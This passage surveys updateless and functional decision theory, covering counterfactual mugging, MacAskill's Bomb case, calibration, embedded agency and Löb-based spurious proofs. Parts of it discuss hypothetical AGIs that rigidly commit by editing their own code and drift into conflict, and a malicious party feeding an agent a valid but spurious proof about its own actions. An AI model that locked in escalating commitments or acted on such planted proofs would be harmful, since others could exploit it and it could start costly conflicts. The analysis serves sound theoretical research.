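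A UDT 1.0 agent chooses what to do on the second occasion given its beliefs about what it does on the first. If it thinks there is a chance g that it pressed green, then green is worth $10 × g and red is worth $5 × (1 − g). Red looks better if g is below one third, so an agent that starts with a low g can end up with only $5. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four complete policies. Green twice is worth $10, red twice is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so it chooses green twice. This problem arises for UDT 1.0 only because the agent can tell the two occasions apart. If they looked identical, a single choice would cover both, and UDT 1.0 would also choose green.

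Choosing an action for every possible observation in advance quickly becomes impractical. With two actions and 30 possible observations, there are 2³⁰ policies, or about a billion. Demski and colleagues prove stability theorems for both versions, but they don't think anyone could build a powerful agent that settles its whole policy in a single calculation.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, defines both versions more formally. The agent cares about a list of programs, one or more of which may describe the universe, and its utility function U assigns a value to each combined history E of how they might run. A function M, the "mathematical intuition", gives the probability of each history if the agent's algorithm returned output Y for input X. The expected utility of Y is then

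Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over the possible histories E.

In UDT 1.1, M takes a whole policy instead of X and Y. Because U applies to entire histories, it has no obvious way to express a preference that *this* copy of the agent prosper more than that one. Dai regards this as another unsolved problem, because people do seem to have such preferences.

### How timeless, updateless and functional theory are related

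Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory includes the algorithmic view but lets the agent update on what it sees, so the agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Yudkowsky and Soares introduced the name "functional decision theory" in 2017. Bensinger says the name was meant to cover theories like UDT in general, which are algorithmic and updateless but neutral about whether an agent should evaluate its options with conditional probabilities, as in EDT, or with something like the do operation. He explains this in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation he posted between MIRI researchers and two philosophers at Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead.

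The 2017 paper uses causal graphs, partly because they were easier to explain to philosophers. Soares recalled that Dai wanted an approach closer to EDT's conditioning, and that this was one reason Dai declined to co-author the paper.

Scott Garrabrant of MIRI described the options in that conversation as a cube, with one axis for each choice: algorithmic or physical, updateless or updating, evidential or causal. His colleague Abram Demski thought nearly everyone who had studied the matter accepted the algorithmic view, while the other two choices were still open to debate. At times he had thought updatelessness was doomed and that researchers would have to find another reason to pay Omega.

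The July 2026 blog post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* suggests treating updatelessness as a promise, separate from the choice between CDT and EDT. The agent commits now to doing whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier. According to the post, people who make this promise have practically no Son-of-CDT problem, because nobody was predicting them in enough detail beforehand. This argument is weaker for an AI whose earlier versions are still stored, because someone could have used them to predict it.

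### Which beliefs should the agent start from?

An updateless agent pays Omega because its starting beliefs gave tails a 50% chance. A puzzle's description supplies those beliefs, but a real updateless agent needs another source for them, and it remains bound by them however much it learns.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) uses an example about lizards to illustrate the danger. An agent that knows little about the world needs broad starting beliefs, which give some probability to very strange possibilities. Suppose it begins with a 50% chance of living on Earth and a 50% chance of living in a world ruled by lizards, who richly reward any agent whose policy is to update and therefore to refuse muggings. The agent then finds itself on Earth, sees no lizards, and is asked by Omega for $10. With the earlier numbers, paying is worth 0.5 × $45 = $22.50, and refusing is worth half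 of whatever the lizards offer. If they offer more than $45, the agent refuses, so its behavior on Earth depends on creatures it has good reason to think don't exist.

In another of Demski's examples, Omega returns every week and asks for $100, always citing the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 each week, provided the agent would have paid that week after losing the toss. A UDT agent that pays once will pay every time, so after a hundred weeks it has spent $10,000 to benefit a world that it knows isn't real.

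Omega can also replace the coin with a distant binary digit of π. Before calculating the digit, the agent may think 0 and 1 equally likely. Afterwards it knows that one of them was never possible. To stay updateless, it has to rank policies by the beliefs it held before the calculation, and in the extreme case by those it held before it knew any mathematics. But predicting a policy's results is largely a mathematical problem, particularly when the other players are programs, so the earlier the beliefs an agent uses, the worse it will be at ranking policies. Nobody has found a satisfactory way to build an agent that is updateless about mathematics. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes one design that turned out to be updateless about which logical theory it was in, but not about the results of computations.

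A natural compromise is to update on calculations but not on observations. A commenter on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) defended this approach. The commenter was willing to let such an agent lose money to an Omega that used digits of π, because such offers should be rare and the agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto doubted that the two kinds of information can always be separated. He was more worried that other agents might not adopt the same compromise and could take advantage of those that did.

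### What else changes when the output changes?

Even an agent with excellent starting beliefs needs to know what would change if its algorithm returned a different output. Pearl's graphs give rules for working this out for physical causes, but nobody has comparable rules for logical dependence. Functional decision theory needs a graph with a node for the agent's algorithm and arrows from it to everything that depends on the output, but nobody knows a procedure for drawing that graph from a detailed description of the world.

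Soares and Fallenstein point out some of the difficulties. The agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even in a different programming language, or when someone had deliberately disguised it. It would also have to handle an opponent that copies its move 80% of the time. A harder case is people who act on a rough impression of how the agent behaves, and whose thinking contains no copy of its algorithm.

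Beckstead asked how a voter could estimate how many extra votes a candidate gets when the voter decides to support them, counting everyone who thinks sufficiently alike. Demski said he would set aside some of what he knew and then go by correlation, as EDT does. He added that voters swayed by decision theory are a very small group, so each should mostly act as if casting a single vote. This advice is sensible, but it relies on judgement, and the theory was supposed to supply a rule.

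Dai acknowledged the gap from the start. His 2009 post assumes a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that produces the required probabilities, without explaining how. Some later versions have the agent search for proofs about its own actions, which creates different difficulties. The gap supports Ngo's complaint that functional decision theory relies on vague intuitions in cases other than Newcomb's problem and exact duplicates.

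### A game that the better predictor loses

Being able to predict an opponent can be a disadvantage. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev in 2011, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human perfectly. The human knows only that the agent is a very good predictor, and reasons that it will foresee whatever he writes and adapt to it, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, the largest number that still gets it paid.

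The agent would have done better if the human had expected it to insist on an equal split. But he relied on a general argument about good predictors and never examined the agent's code. By the time the agent considers what to write, his 9 is fixed, and the agent can only accept it or punish him for it.

Now suppose both players try the human's trick. Each thinks the other will adapt with probability s and otherwise write 5. Writing 9 then has an expected payoff of 9s, while writing 5 guarantees 5, so 9 looks better if s exceeds 5/9, or about 56%. If each player is 60% confident that the other will adapt, both write 9 and get nothing.

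This is a small commitment race. In *The Commitment Races problem*, an agent is "first" if it binds itself before learning what the other has done, mostly regardless of clock time. An agent that keeps thinking may discover that the other has made a commitment it must then give in to, so it has a reason to commit while it still knows very little. Becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once.

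The post describes two hypothetical AGIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely but define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

These standards can differ a good deal. Suppose A and B could each get at most 10. B can get 10 while A gets 5, but each further unit for A reduces B's share by two. The Nash solution gives A 5 and B 10, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them about 6.7. If each AGI has committed to the standard that favours it, each will regard an offer the other considers fair as an attack, and they may end up at war.

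Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the post, argues that intelligence may not protect an AGI from this, because the pressure to commit comes before the AGI is wise enough to resist it. He adds that a program can bind itself far more firmly than a person can, by editing its code. Kokotajlo himself resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and was later glad that he had been unable to make the resolution binding.

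Yudkowsky objected to describing updateless agents as afraid to learn. On his account, an updateless agent responds to any information just as its past self would have wanted, so information can't harm it. Soto accepted this but thought the problem remained, because the agent still has to decide which of its actions should depend on which information. In Slepnev's game, a policy of writing "10 minus whatever my opponent writes" never wastes money, but it gives opponents a reason to write 9. A policy of always writing 5 can't be exploited in that way, but it gets nothing from a stubborn opponent. The better policy depends on the agent's starting beliefs about its opponents, and agents with different beliefs may choose policies that clash.

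Soto also doubts that greater intelligence would solve the problem. As a Go player improves, it beats humans more easily but finds it no easier to beat a copy of itself. Smarter agents would find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. This is a good reason to doubt that superintelligences will avoid costly conflicts simply by being updateless. It doesn't show that they will fight, and Soto himself thinks it likely that most deliberation is safe in practice.

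### Partly updateless agents

"Open-minded" updatelessness, which Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed in 2023, is one of several attempts at a middle course. It lets an agent revise its starting beliefs for certain reasons. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the three gave these reasons as becoming aware of a new possibility and reflecting philosophically on how to set starting beliefs. Seeing a coin land heads is neither, so the agent still pays Omega.

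Demski's version allows more learning, because the agent acts on its beliefs from an earlier time that keeps moving forward. It can therefore pay in an ordinary mugging, but it eventually stops paying for the same coin toss every week, and the lizards stop influencing its decisions. The obvious objection is that an agent that expects to update later has a reason to rewrite itself now so that it won't. Demski answers that this reason is only as good as the agent's present beliefs, and that an agent can expect its later beliefs to be better without yet knowing what they will be. The 2026 post on commitment theory expresses doubt that the open-minded approach works.

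In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski makes a more concrete proposal for an AI that has to learn human values. Suppose its designers know that people value either rainbows or puppies, with a 50% chance of each, and that the AI will find out which within seconds. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 to people who value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 to people who value puppies. If the AI learns which they value and acts on it, the expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95. If it always makes rainbows, the expected value is 50. A fully updateless AI therefore learns what people want, as one would hope.

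The result changes if people also care about what happens in the universe where the other values turned out to be correct. Always making rainbows is then worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, while learning is still worth 95, so a fully updateless AI would make rainbows even after discovering that people value puppies.

Demski's remedy is to have the two hypotheses about human values bargain. If they can't agree, the AI does what an updating agent would do, which gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. The AI departs from this only if some policy benefits both hypotheses, and it then chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains. In this example every change that helps one hypothesis hurts the other, so the AI still makes whatever people turn out to value.

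A commenter thought that the fully updateless AI had been right, because rainbows produce more value if both sets of values apply equally to both universes. Demski replied that the even odds describe people's ignorance of their own values, and that the bargain protects those values whatever they turn out to be. However, people who turned out to value rainbows would get only 100 from the AI that bargains, compared with 200 from the stubborn AI.

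The method fails if one hypothesis is the exact opposite of another, because neither can gain unless the other loses. The product of gains can't rise above zero, so the AI has no reason to prefer even a change that would benefit all the other hypotheses. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning, which tends to produce very broad sets of hypotheses.

Counterfactual mugging is also a difficult case for bargaining. If we treat the heads and tails worlds as separate negotiators, the heads world loses $10 and gets nothing in return, so it won't agree to pay. In a 2024 essay, Demski suggests that it might agree as part of a larger exchange that benefits it elsewhere, but he hasn't worked out what that exchange would be.

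## Is success the right test of a decision theory?

The argument for refusing the extortionist and paying Omega has been that agents who do so end up better off. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory mainly by how much utility its followers get. Some philosophers had proposed similar tests, starting with David Gauthier in 1986. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) compares the decision theorist to a researcher testing drugs. Greene would put the followers of different theories through thought experiments and see how well they do on average, instead of deriving a theory from axioms.

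### Fair problems

A success test must limit which problems count, because for every decision theory there is a problem that punishes its followers. If a demon kills everybody who follows CDT, CDT agents do badly, but this isn't evidence of how well they choose. Greene points out that a flu treatment doesn't become ineffective because someone poisons all the patients who take it and nobody else. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. In a fair problem, a predictor may reward agents for taking one box, but not for following EDT.

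It is hard to define a fair problem exactly. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on behaviour, yet the FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent might win. It would be fairer to compare the FDT agent's result with a CDT agent's result in a game that punishes anyone who acts as a CDT agent does. But Yudkowsky and Soares know of no general way to find the matching version of a problem.

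Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that a causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the payoff depends partly on what is already in the box, which the agent doesn't control. This objection seems right, since calling the problem fair assumes that the prediction depends on the choice in the relevant sense, and two-boxers deny that. Success in fair problems therefore can't be a neutral test for deciding between the two sides.

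The result also depends on which agents one compares. In the Transparent Newcomb problem, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. Among agents who see the million, those who take both boxes get $1,001,000 and those who take only one get $1,000,000. One-boxers are richer on average only because they see the million more often. Schwarz would rather compare how agents do in the same situation, however they got there.

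His Procreation case shows that the other count can give odd results. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, so FDT recommends that he have them. A CDT agent in his place would have no children and a much better life. The FDT agent does better only if the count includes people who were never born. An engineer who could choose only the son's decision theory, not the father's, would not choose FDT here.

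### A bomb in the left-hand box

The best-known objection to FDT is a thought experiment in the philosopher Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent, planning to put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note explaining that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict its actions again.

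FDT recommends Left. If the agent's algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, there would be no bomb, and the agent would save $100. CDT and EDT recommend Right. MacAskill thinks any plausible theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of each action's result should take the action with the best result.

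Following Guaranteed Payoffs can also leave an agent worse off. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 when they arrive. Once in town, he knows the outcome of each choice, so under Guaranteed Payoffs he should keep his money. If he is disposed to do that, the driver will probably predict it and leave him to die.

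In a reply to MacAskill, Demski compared the agent facing the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds, loses, and then calls the bet irrational. An agent that always takes Left meets a bomb once in 10²⁴ cases and saves $100 in the rest. That policy is worth having unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual output.

That answer depends heavily on the error rate being tiny. If there is even one chance in a thousand that the predictor is right only 99% of the time, an agent that takes Left meets a bomb about once in 100,000 cases. The break-even figure then falls to about $10 million, close to what American regulators will spend to prevent one death. An agent that chose policies and had ordinary doubts about predictors might well take Right.

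MacAskill also objects to judging a choice by the beliefs an agent held before it saw the evidence. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have now tasted both and prefer hummus. Your earlier beliefs favour avocado, but you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the agent should use its earlier beliefs to rank whole policies, and that "eat whichever I turn out to like" ranks above "eat avocado". This reply succeeds, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about the bomb, where the best policy and the best act differ.

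A commenter pointed out that the case doesn't specify what the simulation sees. If it sees no bomb, it takes Left. Even under UDT, the real agent can then take Right if it sees a bomb, because nobody was predicting its response to one. If the simulation does see a bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. A selfish person would reason that the choice matters to him only if he is real, and take Right. UDT has trouble expressing this kind of selfishness, but the commenter saw no reason to build an AI that has it.

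### Which algorithm is a calculator running?

FDT also assumes there is a fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends the theory with the example of someone who predicts that a calculator will display 76 for 34 + 42. The person and the calculator depend on the same function, addition.

MacAskill imagines a second calculator, from a foreign country, that shows a minus sign only where ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator finds the sum and then outputs its negative. If the foreign convention is the reverse of ours, both calculators run the same algorithm. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes, and which algorithm each one runs is a matter of interpretation. Whether Newcomb's predictor ran the agent's algorithm would then also be a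 matter of interpretation, and so would FDT's advice. The problem is worse on the many accounts of computation that let one physical process count as running a great many algorithms. Some part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to imagine a different economy whenever it considered a different choice.

Most predictors don't work by running the algorithm of the person they are predicting. If Scots tended to take one box and the English two, a predictor could beat chance by asking people where they came from. Under FDT, this would apparently count as a mere correlation, so the right choice would be to take both boxes. Yet the intuition in favour of one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works. There are many cases between a simple physical cause and a sophisticated predictor, and FDT's advice has to switch from two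 boxes to one somewhere among them.

Demski was not troubled by the switch, since any theory that maximises something changes its advice when one option overtakes another. He also doubted that an agent should take one box against such a weak predictor. He conceded that the calculators pose a big challenge, but argued that anyone who thinks minds are computations needs an account of which computations are running, for instance to decide whether an organism is suffering. This shows that others share the problem but doesn't solve it, and Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that a full statement of FDT requires a theory of algorithmic similarity. The objection is weaker for exact copies of a program, because engineers have already settled what the symbols mean, and much stronger for an AI dealing with people or with other systems that only resemble it.

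### Acts and agents

MacAskill suspects that defenders of CDT and FDT are answering different questions. A criterion of rightness defines what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is the method an agent uses to decide. In chess, checkmate defines winning, but players try to win by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Philosophers mostly offer CDT as a criterion for acts. MacAskill reads the arguments for FDT mainly as arguments about which procedure an agent should run, so he thinks FDT is "not playing the same game". He would use CDT to evaluate acts, characters and rules alike. On this view, defecting can be the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though it is right to be the kind of person who cooperates.

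Greene makes a similar point in terms of experiments. If the experimenter varies the act and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more. If the experimenter varies the decision theory before the predictor examines the agent, the agents whose theory recommends taking one box usually get the million. Both results are correct, but the first experiment measures the effect of the act and the second measures the effect of the decision theory.

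If this compromise holds, the designer's case doesn't depend on who is right about Newcomb's problem. As Soares and Fallenstein note, even CDT recommends building agents that refuse the extortionist. A two-boxer can therefore help look for something better than CDT to build into an AI without changing their view of which acts are rational.

The code this two-boxer would choose differs slightly from FDT because it would ignore predictions based on information from before the code existed, much as Son-of-CDT ignores predictions from before its rewrite. The difference matters in Procreation, where the father acted long before anyone could have designed the son. It should matter less for a new AI, because few predictors would know much about the AI before anyone wrote it. Greene sets such early predictions aside because they test whatever produced the agent (for an AI, its designers) and not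 the agent's own rationality.

MacAskill still expects the best procedure to put into an AI to be far messier than CDT, EDT or FDT, and to depend on particular facts about the world and the available computing power. He himself uses rough rules that a human brain can handle, rather than any of the three theories. The truce gives designers a reason to look beyond CDT, but no reason to expect to find a single elegant theory.

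### Putting an agent into a problem

In *coherent care*, Demski (2026) argues against the truce and distinguishes several ways of seeing decision theory. On the advice stance, decision theory is the study of good advice. The adviser considers a "decision-point", which consists of an agent's beliefs, preferences and available actions at one moment. On the design stance, the theorist compares decision procedures, which are functions that take a decision-point and return an action.

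Demski then defines a decision problem as also being a function, which takes a decision procedure and returns an outcome, possibly with some randomness. The outcome can depend on what the procedure would do at various decision-points, including hypothetical ones, but not on the procedure's code. This definition excludes the demon who kills agents for following CDT. It still allows the game that punishes anyone who acts like an FDT agent, because the problem could contain its own copy of FDT and compare that copy's answers with the procedure's.

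A decision-point can be consistent even if nobody could put a given agent into the situation it describes. Demski's example is the Smoking Lesion, an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them cancer. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion get cancer and 1% of people without it do. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. CDT recommends smoking, while EDT, on the usual account, recommends not smoking because smoking would be evidence that the agent will get cancer.

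Suppose a fifth of the population has the lesion and everyone follows CDT. Everyone then smokes, so the cancer rate among smokers is 0.2 × 99% + 0.8 × 1% = 20.6%, the same as in the whole population, and smoking is no longer a sign of the lesion. A CDT agent that knows how it decides can't believe that the statistics in the story apply to agents like itself. Demski calls a problem "calibrated" for a decision procedure if the beliefs given in the problem match what happens when agents use that procedure, and the Smoking Lesion isn't calibrated for CDT.

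This weakens the case against EDT too. Yudkowsky and Soares count the Smoking Lesion as a success for FDT over EDT, but an EDT agent with accurate beliefs about agents like itself would see no connection between its choice and the lesion, and would smoke. The usual version of the problem seems to break their own requirement that a fair problem involve accurate beliefs, though Evidential Blackmail meets it.

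The Transparent Newcomb problem looks similar at first, since some agents will never see the situation it describes. In Demski's version, Omega considers what the agent would do if it saw the large box full, and fills that box only if the agent would then leave the small one. Demski states the problem for an agent that sees a full box, but he analyzes one that sees an empty box and concludes that it is better to leave the small box even then. A commenter objected that an agent facing an empty large box should obviously take both. With the usual sums of money and an Omega that predicts perfectly, the policies pay as follows.

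| If the large box is full | If it is empty | Omega checks the "full" case | Omega checks the "empty" case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the small box | Leave the small box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Leave the small box | Take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Take both | Leave the small box | $0 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The commenter is right about the version Demski states. In that version, an agent that sees an empty large box gains nothing by leaving the small one, and it loses $1,000 whenever a fallible Omega has wrongly left the large box empty. Demski says in a note that the differences between versions matter little on most theories, but they change the best policy. If Omega checked only what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty, an updateless agent would take both boxes on seeing the million. Demski's main argument still holds after the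 correction, because in his version an agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million never gets to see it.

Transparent Newcomb passes Demski's preferred test, which he calls observation calibration. After each observation, the agent's beliefs must match the true probabilities given that observation, but the rule doesn't apply to observations that never occur. Omega can therefore ask a two-boxer what it would do with a full box, even though it will never face one. We can put any decision procedure into the problem and calculate what it earns. Demski concludes that one-boxing is better and that the two sides are no longer just asking different questions.

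He also describes a stricter test, on which Omega may not fool even an imagined agent. The agent then knows only that it *seems* to see a full box, and must assign the correct probability to existing only in Omega's prediction. On this test, a CDT agent that cares about the real agent's money can take one box for ordinary causal reasons. Taking one box gets the real box filled if the agent is imaginary and loses $1,000 if it is real, so it is the better choice when the chance of being imaginary exceeds about 0.1%. Demski sees some merit in both tests, but leans towards observation calibration because it seems to cover more problems.

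David Lewis had resisted such requirements because he wanted decision theory to advise partly rational agents too, including those that don't know their own minds. Demski replies that designers don't add flaws on purpose. They do add them by accident, though. Demski also accepts that calibration is an idealisation that a theory of learning should eventually replace.

Calibration alone doesn't refute the truce. Bomb passes the calibration test, since one in a trillion trillion of the agents that would take Left really does see a bomb. Concluding that this agent should take Left also requires judging procedures by their average results, as Demski acknowledges. MacAskill could accept every definition in the essay and still say that it explains which agent to build, not what this agent should do.

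### Decisions that share a purpose

Demski also argues from what he calls the naturalist stance, which treats agency as something found in the world. The parts of an animal mostly serve common purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. He thinks an agent's decisions should also serve common purposes, so good advice shouldn't set them against each other. The truce allows advice that does. A CDT agent might pay for a lock on Monday to stop itself from giving in to extortion, then pay a locksmith to open it on Tuesday once the threat has arrived.

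One way to detect such a conflict is to ask whether some other procedure would be better by the agent's preferences at every decision point. Demski doesn't insist that the remedy is always to be updateless. An agent may refuse to pay Omega after losing the coin toss if it cares only about the real world and the coin's outcome helps settle which world that is. He says he hasn't fully worked this out. If he is right, part of the dispute about rational choice is about what the agent values, and designers who want an AI to pay Omega would have to make it care about a world in which the coin landed the other way.

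## How can an agent that knows its own code weigh actions it will not take?

A theorist can substitute different decision procedures into the same problem and calculate how well each performs, as Demski does. An agent can't do this with itself, because it is a fixed program and part of the problem. But to choose well, it still has to evaluate actions that its own code rules out.

### Outside the world and inside it

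AIXI, Marcus Hutter's 2000 mathematical model of a general agent, avoids this difficulty by placing the agent outside its world. In each round, AIXI sends an action to an unknown environment and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every program q that might be producing these replies and gives each a weight of 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A 10-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program with about one in a million. AIXI discards the programs that don't fit what it has seen, then takes the first step of the plan with the highest total reward, averaged over the remaining programs by weight.

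*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen and affects the game only through the controller. For him the game is a function from button presses to pixels, so it has a definite output even for buttons he never presses. He can hold every version of the game in his head, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. AIXI has the same advantages in an extreme form, since no computer could run it but a computer could run any environment it considers.

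Their other character, Emmy, is an embedded agent. She is smaller than her world and made of the same stuff, so the world may contain copies of her, and events in it can damage or rewrite her. A seed AI is in her position. Emmy's action is itself a fact about her world, and she has no separate function that she can feed one action after another.

Emmy might borrow Alexei's method by imagining a different program in her place and working out the result. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, grants that this gives the right values in simple worlds where the result depends only on what the agent does. But the method requires someone to have marked which part of the world is the agent. If an unmarked copy of Emmy is in the next room, the copy keeps running the old code after the swap, and Emmy defects against it, as CDT would. Benson-Tilsen wants an agent that can discover its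 copies by logical deduction. Such an agent has to work out what would follow from a logical counterfactual, the impossible supposition that its own code, unchanged, returned a different answer.

### Actions with probability zero

EDT evaluates an action by conditional probability, which is a ratio:

P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A).

If Emmy knows that she won't take action A, then P(A) and P(B and A) are both 0, so the conditional probability P(B | A) is 0/0, which is undefined. A deterministic agent that knows its code and its input can't avoid this under standard Bayesian theory, because the theory assumes that an ideal reasoner is certain of every logical truth, including what a given program returns.

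Real hardware sometimes fails, so no action has a probability of exactly zero. Soares and Fallenstein show why this doesn't help much. In their example, an agent is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and would take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a robot can go left, which is worth 5, or right, which is worth 10 if the robot is in working order. A damaged robot would go on to cause harm, for a total of −100. The robot's program sends it left, so it would go right only if it were damaged. The expected value given that it goes right is therefore −100, so it goes left. Now suppose the robot had started out thinking there was a 1% chance that it would go right while undamaged. Almost none of its right turns would then be due to damage, so going right would be worth about 10, and the robot would go right. Each expectation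 leads to the behaviour that confirms it. The conditional probabilities are correct in both cases, and an onlooker should use them to guess whether the robot is damaged, but they don't determine which way the robot should go.

CDT handles this case easily because the do operation removes the arrow from the cosmic ray to the action. However, a CDT agent still defects against its copies.

### The five-and-ten problem

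An agent could instead look for proofs about what each action leads to. This seems safer than relying on correlations, but it can fail even when the choice is between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing the problem, which comes from a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It can also express statements about programs and proofs, by encoding them as numbers. If □P means "PA proves P", Löb's theorem is

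□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, if PA can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", then PA can prove P. PA can therefore prove that implication only for statements it can prove anyway. For example, if PA could prove "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it could also prove 0 = 1.

In Demski and Garrabrant's version of the problem, the universe is a program U that pays $10 if the agent, a program A, returns 10 and $5 if A returns 5. The agent has the source code of both programs. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if A returns 5 then U pays x, and if A returns 10 then U pays y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

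Surprisingly, the agent can find such a proof. Let P be the statement "if A returns 5 then U pays 5, and if A returns 10 then U pays 0". The following argument uses only the source code, so PA can carry it out.

1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find it.
3. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
4. U therefore pays 5, which makes the first half of P true.
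5. "A returns 10" is false. In formal logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so the second half of P is also true.
6. P is therefore true.

PA has now proved that if P is provable in PA, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Every step is valid, and P is true, because the agent never returns 10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More time to think doesn't help, because the agent makes the error only if it searches long enough to find the proof.

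In this simple universe, "if A returns 10 then U pays 10" has a very short proof, so an agent that tried short proofs first and compared the payoffs it had proved would take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant accept this objection for this universe. In a universe that is harder to predict, however, the legitimate proofs get longer while the spurious ones stay about the same length, because they don't depend on the details of how the universe works.

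The agent also may not control which proof it sees first. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives a proof from outside, checks it, and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious supplier can give it a spurious proof that passes every check. This would be a security weakness in any system that treated a valid proof about its own actions as sufficient reason to act.

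Benson-Tilsen traces the error to the agent's knowledge of its own search order. For each action, his agent accepts the first payoff it can prove. Suppose it starts by looking for a proof that taking the $5 bill yields 5. It will take the $5 if the first payoff it tries to prove for the $10 bill is 0, but the $10 if that first payoff is 10. Its choice depends on the order in which a programmer happened to list the possible payoffs.

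### Proof-based UDT

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of updateless decision theory that chooses its policy by searching for proofs. It uses a list of outcomes, ordered from best to worst, and a list of policies.

1. Take the best outcome on the list.
2. For each policy in turn, ask whether PA proves "if the agent's algorithm returns this policy, this outcome results".
3. If the answer is yes, adopt that policy and stop.
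4. If the answer is no for every policy, repeat the search with the next-best outcome.
5. If no outcome is left, adopt the first policy on the list.

This method is attractive because nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are. A proof that a policy leads to an outcome must account for every copy that affects that outcome, even one written in another programming language.

Soares and Fallenstein run the algorithm on a version of Retro Blackmail in which the program cannot install a patch. The outcomes, in millions of dollars, are 0 if the researcher never attacks, −100 if the program pays, and −150 if it refuses after an attack. The algorithm starts with 0 and tries "pay". If the program's algorithm returns "pay", the researcher's model of it also pays and the researcher attacks, so there is no proof that paying leads to 0. The algorithm then tries "refuse". The model also refuses,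 so the researcher does not attack, and PA can prove that the outcome is 0. The algorithm adopts "refuse" without checking the other two outcomes.

The method gives strange advice about other programs. Suppose the policies High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and someone uses the algorithm to find the best policy for a program whose entire code is "return Low". PA proves that this program never returns Med, so it also proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3", because anything follows from a false supposition. If the algorithm tries Med before High, it recommends Med. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a program this simple has any options at all, or is more like a rock with "Low" written on it.

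Benson-Tilsen showed that an agent that runs the algorithm on itself avoids this error. Suppose the agent selected a policy because PA had proved that the agent would never adopt it. The agent adopts whatever it selects, so PA would have proved something false. If PA proves only truths, this can't happen, so the proof behind the agent's choice can't rely on the agent never adopting the policy.

To avoid spurious proofs, the agent must start its search with the best outcome. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other search order guarantees the best result for agents of this simple kind. The order works much like an explicit rule that Vladimir Nesov had suggested earlier, which researchers call "playing chicken with the universe". Under that rule, the agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. If PA is sound, the agent never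 has to act on the rule, but having it is enough to block the spurious proofs.

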